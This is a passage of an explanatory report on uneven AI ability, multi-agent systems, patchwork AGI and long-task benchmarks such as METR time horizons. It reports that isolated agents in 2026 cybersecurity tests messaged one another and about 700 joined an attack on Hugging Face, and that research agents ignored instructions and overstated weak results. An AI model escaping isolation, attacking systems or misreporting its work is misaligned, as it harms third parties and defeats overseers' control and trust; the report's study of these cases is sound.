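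A useful next test would require the same kind of reasoning in a different format, such as games described in words or played on a board of hexagons. If Astra learned those games just as quickly, practice on the original format would be a poor explanation for its score.

### Does uneven ability show separate skills?

AI researchers call a system jagged if it is strong at one task and weak at another that people find about equally difficult. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It also cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made them worse at others that looked similar.

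Jaggedness looks like evidence for separate skills, because a single ability that served two tasks should work on both. The foundation makes a version of this argument in its paper. It claims that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly, as in mathematics and programming, so models fail where either condition is missing. On this view "jagged" is the wrong word, because it suggests a general intelligence with odd gaps, when models have only the abilities their developers trained in each field. The foundation wrote this when the best score on its games was 0.5 per cent, so its September results weaken the argument, unless training on the format explains them.

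The paper contrasts the models with people, whose reasoning, it says, does not depend on knowledge of the field. But people's abilities are uneven too, as Chollet's 2019 paper describes. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. They pack two-dimensional shapes well, three-dimensional ones less easily and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Most cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Yet those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and Chollet does not conclude that people lack general intelligence. He compares it to physical fitness, which makes people better at many sports but would not help them on the surface of Venus.

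This reply is somewhat persuasive because jaggedness is defined by comparison with people. Any mind with a different history would look jagged to us, as we would to it. The reply shows that unevenness is compatible with a shared ability, but it gives no reason to think AI models have one.

Gans's model shows how one method can produce uneven results. He imagines every possible task as a point on a line. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known answers on either side, in the best way possible. For a task between two known points, x₁ and x₂, its expected squared error is

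(x − x₁)(x₂ − x) / (x₂ − x₁)

which averages one-sixth of the gap. The same rule produces every answer, yet a task in a gap of length 8 has on average four times the error of a task in a gap of length 2. So the errors follow the supply of data even though the AI has only one method.

In this model, jaggedness can survive rapid progress because doubling the density of known points halves every error but leaves the ratio between errors unchanged. Gaps of length 8 and 2 shrink to 4 and 1, and the ratio remains four to one. Users also encounter large gaps more often than the number of such gaps suggests. With equal numbers of gaps of length 2 and 8, the average gap is 5, but a task chosen at random falls in the longer kind 80 per cent of the time, and the average gap around it is 6.8. This is only a mathematical illustration, and Gans assumes that known points fall at random, whereas developers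 can aim new data at the largest gaps.

### Missing data about thinking

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. Models learn mostly from what people write and do, and some mental processes leave few traces in that record. For example, when an author notices that a chapter is dull and deletes it, the published book doesn't show that judgment. Mineault and colleagues call such processes cognitive dark matter, and they include monitoring one's own performance, changing a strategy that isn't working, learning throughout life, and understanding other people.

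Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move wins. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with pieces the user could drag, but usually included an impossible position. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would check that the positions worked. One of the systems had loaded a chess library that could have checked them but did not use it. The researchers expect later models to fix this particular fault, and regard it as a symptom of poor self-monitoring.

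They propose to fill the gap with recordings of people thinking aloud, measurements of where they look, and brain data from complex tasks. This would also test the theory, since if models fail because they lack such data, supplying it should reduce the failures. Until then, it is too easy to explain any failure by naming a mental process that the model must be missing.

The account by Mineault and colleagues also fits partly on each side of the dispute. They attribute uneven ability to the supply of data, as someone who believes in separate skills would. But self-monitoring is a shared ability, useful in nearly every field, so a model that acquired it should improve at many things together.

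Recent gaps look rather like this. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, the professor behind the Auden course and the 182-page economics paper, described leading models as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in some areas, but it took an expert to find out where they could be trusted. In November 2026, he wrote in One Useful Thing that the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

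The system handled unfamiliar work well. It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. The six games it made worked the first time. Its weaknesses were in judgement. After he complained that the Auden course was joyless, it produced a childish game about ringing bells. It explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. The economics paper grew long because the system answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It could correct the faults in the course within minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

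Mollick also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming projects. He stopped the trial before launch, partly because the plan relied on infrastructure that did not exist yet and that the AI had assumed would be easy to build. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes Mollick wondering how long the Jagged AGI phase will last.

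### Failures that follow data or difficulty

The two readings of jaggedness predict different failures. A model with separately trained skills should fail where training data are scarce, even on easy tasks, while a model with a shared ability should fail on hard tasks, even in fields with plenty of data. The furniture maker could test the two readings by grouping price clauses by how common they are and how hard they are to apply. These success rates are invented to show the two patterns.

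| Kind of clause | Separate skills | Shared ability |
|---|---|---|
| Common and easy | 95% | 95% |
| Common and hard | 85% | 60% |
| Rare and easy | 40% | 90% |
| Rare and hard | 30% | 55% |

Common tasks are often easy and rare ones hard, so the informative rows are the middle two, which separate rarity from difficulty. Difficulty must be measured by something other than the model's own failures, such as the time people need when the clause is new to them. ARC Prize does this for games by testing people. Rarity is harder to judge because companies seldom reveal their training data.

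In Gans's model, an AI with one method can also fail where data are scarce. The manager could distinguish this from a missing skill by putting the missing facts in the prompt. If a paragraph explaining an unfamiliar index raised the success rate on rare, easy clauses from 40 to 90 per cent, the AI would have lacked only information. If the rate stayed at 40, the AI would probably lack the skill to use that information.

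Cheng and colleagues found that models needed direct training on logic grids and tables, which are probably scarce in pre-training data, so those failures probably came from a lack of practice. In a study of facts that models knew in only one language, putting the relevant text in the prompt removed most of the failures, so there the models mostly lacked access to information. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and that it beats most systems built for robots on one simulated benchmark. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a striking exception to the rule that a model's abilities depend on its training data, though that data may well have included related material.

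A shortage of data doesn't explain Mollick's examples, since the internet has plenty of both poetry and economics. Fable showed the same weakness in both, which suggests that it lacks something both jobs need. That may be feedback, because software can check a calculation but cannot easily detect that a course is joyless. A developer could test whether the two weaknesses have a common cause by training a copy of the model to recognise and cut dull material in literature courses only, then checking whether its economics papers also became shorter and better.

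## Systems assembled from models, tools and agents

A developer who finds a gap in a model's abilities can train the model further or connect it to something that fills the gap. A model that multiplies badly can use a calculator, and one that has never read a new tax rule can look it up. If the combined system does something that none of its parts does alone, it is an assembly in the sense defined earlier.

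### One memo, several parts

A model that uses tools works in a loop, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write as

αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the record of everything so far, starting with the user's request. The model applies its decision rule π to the record to choose an action aₜ, such as a web search. The environment E returns a result oₜ, and f adds the action and its result to the record. The loop repeats until the model gives its final answer.

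For the contract memo, the record starts with the Portuguese contract and the manager's request. The model translates the text and finds the clause that lets the supplier pass on any rise in the index above 3 per cent. It looks up the index, which rose by 8 per cent. It then works out the calculation needed, 480,000 × (0.08 − 0.03), and sends it to a calculator. The calculator returns 24,000, and the model writes the memo.

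A developer can also divide the job among agents. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, might send the contract to a translation agent, get the index from a data agent and pass both results to a calculation agent. Each agent runs its own loop and keeps its own record, so its only information about the others' work comes from their messages.

So every agent can do its job correctly and the memo can still be wrong. Suppose an annex defines "the index" as a steel price index, which rose by 5 per cent. The orchestrator asks for a translation of the main text only. The data agent is asked for Portugal's inflation index and correctly reports 8 per cent. The memo then gives €24,000 instead of the correct €9,600. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives exact conditions for such failures. In its experiments, varying how the models reasoned did not remove the failures, but making some part of the system responsible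 for the missing information did.

### From AI services to patchwork AGI

In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described general capability as a collection of limited parts, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his argument that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many task-specific services than from a single all-purpose agent. Some of Drexler's services develop new services, so the collection can grow to handle unfamiliar tasks. For example, if no service can read a Finnish lease, another service builds one that can.

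This would let a system do a wide range of tasks without relying on one ability for all of them. But a service that can build a competent service for almost any task would itself need a fairly general ability, so Drexler's scheme may only move that ability elsewhere. In a related proposal for present-day agents, Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues want developers to combine agents with deliberately limited abilities and budgets, as a complement to making single agents more powerful.

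Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and suggest that it may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. The agents would pass each task to the one with the best skills or tools for it, and would break up tasks that none could do alone.

In their example of a financial report, agent A asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can. The agents differ mainly in the tools their developers gave them, which weakens the example. One model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could probably write the whole report.

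Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons to expect a patchwork of agents with different skills. Developers often design an agent's supporting software for a particular field, which can make the agent worse at other work. Frontier models are also too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have reason to buy cheaper specialists that are good enough.

Specialized AI systems can help one another only if they can find each other and exchange work. Shared protocols make this easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

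The cost of delegation limits how far such a network can grow. Suppose an orchestrator can translate a clause itself for 10 cents and a specialist charges 4 cents. Delegating saves money only if finding the specialist, explaining the job and checking the result cost less than 6 cents in total. If these costs stay high, agents will delegate little and the network will remain sparse. If standards bring them close to zero, the network could grow very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity, because firms had to reorganise before they could benefit.

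A patchwork AGI could form gradually, as agents with new skills joined the network, or suddenly, when someone introduced a better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator. People could do some of the narrow tasks as long as agents set the goals and coordinated the work, though Tomašev and colleagues accept that this would be a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

General ability spread across a network of agents might be hard to notice, because evaluators would have no single system to test. One proposal is to look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. Evaluators could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

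### Task skill and coordination skill

The patchwork hypothesis depends on whether agents can work together, which is different from how well each does its own task. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate the two in an economic model of firms that employ people, AI agents or both. In the model, each worker has task skills, called competence, and a coordination skill.

In their simplest case, the tasks are coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills in coding, a, and in writing, b:

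L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean stays low if either skill is low, so a coder or a writer alone has a competence of only 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together they average 5 at each task, so their competence is 5.

Output per worker also depends on the number of workers m and their average coordination skill c:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the cost of keeping more people informed, as long as c is below 1. Coders and writers both have a coordination skill of 0.75, which gives these results:

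| Firm | Competence | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Two coders | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| One coder and one writer | 5 | 12.2 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 |

Most of the gain comes from combining different skills. Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a team of them is more like the two coders. The theoretical model shows why tests of individual agents could miss this gain, but it assumes that mixing skills helps, so it can't show that real teams of agents benefit.

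Coordination skill determines how large a firm should be. Output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, which is six workers when c is 0.75. Imas and colleagues then add a coordinator, who scores only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Alone she would produce about 2.4, the least of anyone, so a benchmark that tested her alone would rank her last. But adding her to a firm of six raises its total output from about 83 to 91. Her coordination skill affects every job, as the manager's did in the office that wrote the contract memo.

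If average coordination skill rose above 1, each additional worker would make the others more productive and firms could keep growing. Imas and colleagues think AI agents might reach that point, because copies of a model can exchange complete records of their work and have no careers to protect.

### Do agents divide the work?

Present agents seem well short of it. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a team's output grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce about three to five times as much. They add that the estimate probably understates the value of such teams, because it ignores the time saved by working in parallel. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who reports that agents trained as a group easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the work.

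Kim and colleagues tested when dividing work among agents improves results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, instructions and total computation the same. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower on a planning game. Several agents can work on different parts of a financial question at once, whereas each step of a plan depends on the steps before it. Adding agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

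These results suggest that the furniture maker should divide a review of 200 contracts among several agents but give each memo to a single agent. They also suggest that teams become less useful as single agents improve, which counts against part of the patchwork hypothesis.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently, but only 4.4 under a central coordinator. Imas and colleagues repeat the first figure as evidence of poor coordination. That figure deserves caution, because error multiplication did not significantly predict performance in Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis.

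Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured what agents lose by having to communicate. They gave a model a complete puzzle, then gave two copies of the model half the information each and let them exchange messages. The tax is the difference between the average scores:

tax = score alone with all the information − score of the pair

The study used 32 tasks that a single agent could solve easily, so a large drop in success when agents worked together would mostly reflect problems with collaboration. Among the 11 models tested, the weakest were about half as successful together as alone. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost some.

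Agents in failed conversations were more likely than those in successful ones to invent facts, neglect to ask for information they lacked, answer before combining the two halves, or accept a partner's answer without checking it. Instructions that addressed these faults recovered a substantial part of the loss. Many pairs therefore had the abilities they needed but did not use them together.

Better instructions may not be enough for larger teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Teams in that study often did hardly better than single agents, and simple changes to the instructions did not fix the failures. *ToMAS* (2026), which draws on the same research, attributes most of the failures to poor specification and coordination, and fewer to weaknesses in the underlying models.

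Agents sometimes divide work successfully. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that agents coordinating to search for software vulnerabilities built their own tools and learned to specialise in different kinds of vulnerability. But these agents did not rely on each other's results, and the Red Team warns that coordination becomes much harder when agents do.

Agents can also organise themselves without permission. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how evaluators would grade them instead of doing their assigned tasks. The incident is also evidence that large groups of agents can coordinate, even if developers can't yet direct them reliably.

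### Testing the model or the system

When an assembled system writes a good memo, it is not obvious how much the model contributed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's proposal for comparing AI with ten human mental faculties, argues that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also be a poor way to predict how the product performs. Human brains have specialised parts too, and we judge a person's intelligence without testing each part separately.

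The opposing view is that such a test counts the tools' work as the model's. Burnell and colleagues concede that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. They recommend giving people in the comparison group the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much each part of the system contributed. The harness can have a large effect on scores. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed by about 37 points between two harnesses.

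In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) regards a language model as a store of patterns and argues that general intelligence also needs a layer above it that selects patterns, checks the reasoning, keeps a record and decides when to stop. If he is right, testing the model alone would leave out something essential to general intelligence. But he also claims that training a model to reason does not supply this layer. That claim is hard to reconcile with how Astra checked its own predictions in one of the ARC games.

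Both kinds of test are useful, for different purposes. The furniture maker only needs to know whether the system writes reliable memos. A forecaster also needs to know whether an improvement came from the model or from an added program, such as one that only recognises Portuguese price clauses.

### The removal test

An evaluator can find out more by taking away or replacing one part of the system, repeating the same tasks with the same total computation, and observing whether the rest adapts, degrades a little or fails. For the contract system, the results might look like this:

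| Change | If the rest adapts | If the rest fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the calculator | The model writes out the multiplication | Memos cite the right clause with wrong figures |
| Remove the translation agent | The orchestrator translates the contract | No memo, or one that guesses at the clause |
| Use a weaker orchestrator | The other agents ask for missing information | Each piece is correct but the pieces do not fit |

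If the orchestrator translates almost as well as the missing agent, that agent added speed or convenience but little ability. If the system fails on Portuguese contracts but handles English ones as well as before, translation was a separate part, as in the company assistant with forty programs. Failure on every task is harder to interpret, because a broken message system would also cause it. The evaluator would have to check whether the remaining agents still do good work when someone gives them the right material.

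Removing one part at a time can hide the importance of parts that substitute for each other. Suppose the system writes 80 good memos out of 100, and 78 if it loses only its calculator or only its ability to run code. If it loses both, it might write only 45. The evaluator should therefore also remove parts in pairs, which for ten parts means 45 more tests.

Replacing a part is often more informative than removing it, since a system with a missing part may stop merely because it is waiting for a reply. A demanding test would replace the translation agent with one that occasionally confuses *no que exceder* with *se exceder*. A system that only passes results along would then report €38,400, while one that checked the translation against the contract could still reach €24,000. Sun and colleagues similarly paired models of different strength. The loss in these mixed pairs was closer to the stronger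 partner's than to the midpoint between the two, which suggests that a strong agent can partly compensate for a weak one.

The most important test of a team of agents is to compare it with a single agent that has all the team's tools and its whole budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for this kind of comparison because a team can beat a single request to one model without showing collective intelligence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at lower cost. If one agent does the work as well as the team, the team's success is not evidence that combining specialists can produce general capability.

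Outsiders testing a commercial product can often switch off web search or code execution, but they usually can't replace the main model or the software that directs requests, so the full test would need the developer's help. Removing a part that the system had always had in training would be especially informative, because a system that found another way to do the job would be more likely to cope with a task its designers had not planned for.

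## From separate tasks to whole jobs

The contract memo is a small job with an obvious order of work, and the purchasing manager has already decided she wants it. Suppose she instead asks an AI system to cut what the company spends on hinges, drawer runners and other bought-in parts by 5 per cent over the next year. The company has 200 supplier contracts. The system has to choose its own steps. It could read every contract, start with the twenty largest, or look for cheaper suppliers. It has to stay consistent, so that a memo from the third week uses the same inflation forecast as one from the first. It should notice mistakes, such as a saving it has counted twice. It also has to decide when to stop, because at some point another memo costs more than it saves.

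Separate tests of translation, analysis and writing don't measure any of this, so a system could do well on every step and still fall far below the limits on joint success calculated earlier.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to have the skills and knowledge for single steps but struggled to string long sequences of actions together. METR therefore began to measure the length of tasks that agents can complete.

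### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half of the time. It does not depend on the agent's own working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

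METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

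If an agent solves 1,000 separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide up the problems without talking to one another. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools. A longer horizon is therefore some evidence that agents have become better at managing a job.

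But task length is a poor measure of integration. Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a system could have a horizon of many hours and little ability outside those fields. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar rates of growth but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also come with clear instructions and definite criteria for success, so whoever wrote them has already made some of the decisions that a whole job requires. The human times reflect how long a task takes a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who knows nothing about the project's history.

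The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole range, but that the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling the time horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same gain in ability at every length.

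### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose that for every minute a person would need, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50 per cent horizon h is its half-life:

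p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is the same for every agent:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

This pattern would arise if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. The pattern would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 per cent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

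Results for later models fit a constant failure rate less well. On the suite it used in 2025, METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, which is 9 per cent as long. A constant failure rate would have given an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes.

Some of this discrepancy comes from the measurement. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected an error in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads the values from METR's data file, now gives Opus 4.5 horizons of about 49 minutes and 4.9 hours, a ratio of 17 per cent. The model was the same, so the change must come from the tasks and the fitting. But 17 per cent is still only about half of what a constant failure rate predicts. For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio is again about 10 per cent.

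Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty could produce such ratios even if Ord's idea holds for every single task. Imagine an agent that faces two kinds of task. On 60 per cent of them its half-life is 1,100 minutes, and on the other 40 per cent it is 30 minutes. For tasks that take a person 28 minutes, the agent completes 98 per cent of the first kind and 52 per cent of the second:

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.52 ≈ 0.80

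For tasks of 291 minutes, it completes 83 per cent of the first kind and hardly any of the second:

0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.00 ≈ 0.50

So its horizons are 28 and 291 minutes, close to those of Opus 4.5 on the older suite, even though its chance of failure stays constant throughout each task. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote.

METR's data show a good deal of such variation. GPT-5 has a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of these tasks.

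### Does the risk change during a task?

A low ratio could also mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord came round to this view in 2026, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the horizon curve cannot support it. When the 80 per cent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 per cent one, exactly the same curve can come from tasks on which the risk falls, tasks on which it rises, or a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates.

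Zhao uses repeated runs to tell these cases apart. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should complete a two-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a four-hour task once, since both involve four hours of risk. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. In METR's data, the leading models succeeded twice in a row more often than they succeeded once on tasks twice as long. For the median leading model, two successes in a row were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, depending on the suite.

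This suggests that the risk of failure rises with length, as it would if early mistakes spoiled later work. The evidence is not strong. It rests on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, including that runs of the same task are independent, and on the newer suite the result disappears for tasks whose human times METR actually measured. The result could also arise because tasks that take people twice as long are simply more than twice as hard for AI. Separating the two explanations would require running agents on the same task at several lengths, and METR's data contain no such tasks. Zhao's analysis does show that nobody has yet found good evidence that agents settle into a job and become less likely to fail as it goes on.

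If difficulty varies from task to task, the furniture maker's manager can find out which jobs suit the system and hand those over whole. If the risk rises during every job, she should divide all of them into shorter pieces and check each piece.

### The limits of METR's measurements

The latest usable estimates in METR's data file are for models from early 2026. According to Metavert's 6 October reading, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written from inside METR, explains why. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. The best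 models also now solve nearly everything in the suite, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart.

For most jobs, a buyer wants a success rate above 80 per cent. If a system fails at a constant rate as it works and has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task, its 99 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes 99 per cent of the time, is only about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

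*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's attempt to get past these limits. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Abilities whose results software can check, such as programming, continued to improve exponentially.

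### Work that passes and work that is finished

Automatic scoring makes long tasks practical to test, but it measures only part of what an employer wants. A program can pass every test and still break the conventions of its project or be too hard for the next programmer to understand. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automated tests do. This matters for integration because an agent whose code works but doesn't fit the project has done only part of the job.

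*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents one score for the workflows they complete from beginning to end and another that credits verified progress. It has 108 computer workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Each workflow typically takes an agent more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original version. In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* reported results for two of Alibaba's computer-operating models.

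| Model | Completed workflows | Credit including partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

The smaller model often did a fair amount of the work on workflows it did not complete. It earned about 37 per cent of the credit on these workflows on average, assuming a completed workflow earns full credit.

Still, some gap between the two columns is unavoidable. If every workflow had five checkpoints and the model had an independent 48.4 per cent chance of passing each one, it would complete fewer than 3 per cent of the workflows. It actually completed 18.5 per cent, so its successes must cluster in particular workflows, much as GPT-5's did in METR's tasks. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't measure how badly the parts fit together.

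*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the failures Yuan and colleagues analysed involve losing track of constraints or of information from earlier steps, missing changes that the screen does not show, and not verifying results. Qwen-CUA averaged 219 steps over all workflows but 186 on those where it earned some credit, so its completely unsuccessful attempts were longer on average. Those workflows may have been harder, but we would also expect this from an agent that does not notice that its approach has failed.

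Two tests of AI on paid work, both from October 2025, gave very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and concluded that the best models were approaching experts in work quality. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents entire freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to an acceptable standard.

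A GDPval task requires one deliverable, such as a report, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context. Whoever supplies that context has done some of the planning. A freelance project leaves more of the planning to the agent, but many of the projects also involve video, architecture or 3D design, so an agent may fail because it cannot handle the files. Both results are now a year old and are a better guide to what the tests measure than to what current systems can do.

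### Two research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a whole job. The team found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent, which could not look up the answer because it was unpublished. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, its own computer and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

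The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing dense and the conclusions unsupported. They rated originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4.

The agents' failures closely match the demands of a whole job. They began well in choosing what to do, with ideas much like the original authors', but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They did not follow instructions on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews or how long the paper could be. Both also stopped too early, having spent less than half of their model budget and with hours left, although their papers did not meet the standard they had set themselves.

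The agents sent drafts to other AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. So the system could detect the faults and could have run better experiments, but detecting the faults hardly affected which experiments it ran. This failure of composition resembles Mollick's experience with a later model, which answered every criticism of its economics paper with more analysis.

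Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and, having spent months on the same question, may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores this low from reviewers who were confident or certain of their judgement are unlikely to be due to luck. To check whether the harness was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan further trials with newer models, which may do better.

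Agents are more successful with smaller pieces of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often they complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. If the chance of failure were the same for every hour of work, an agent that completed 46 per cent of tasks of one length would complete about 21 per cent of those twice as long. The actual figure of 35 per cent is a further sign that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The differences are large in OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, in which agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

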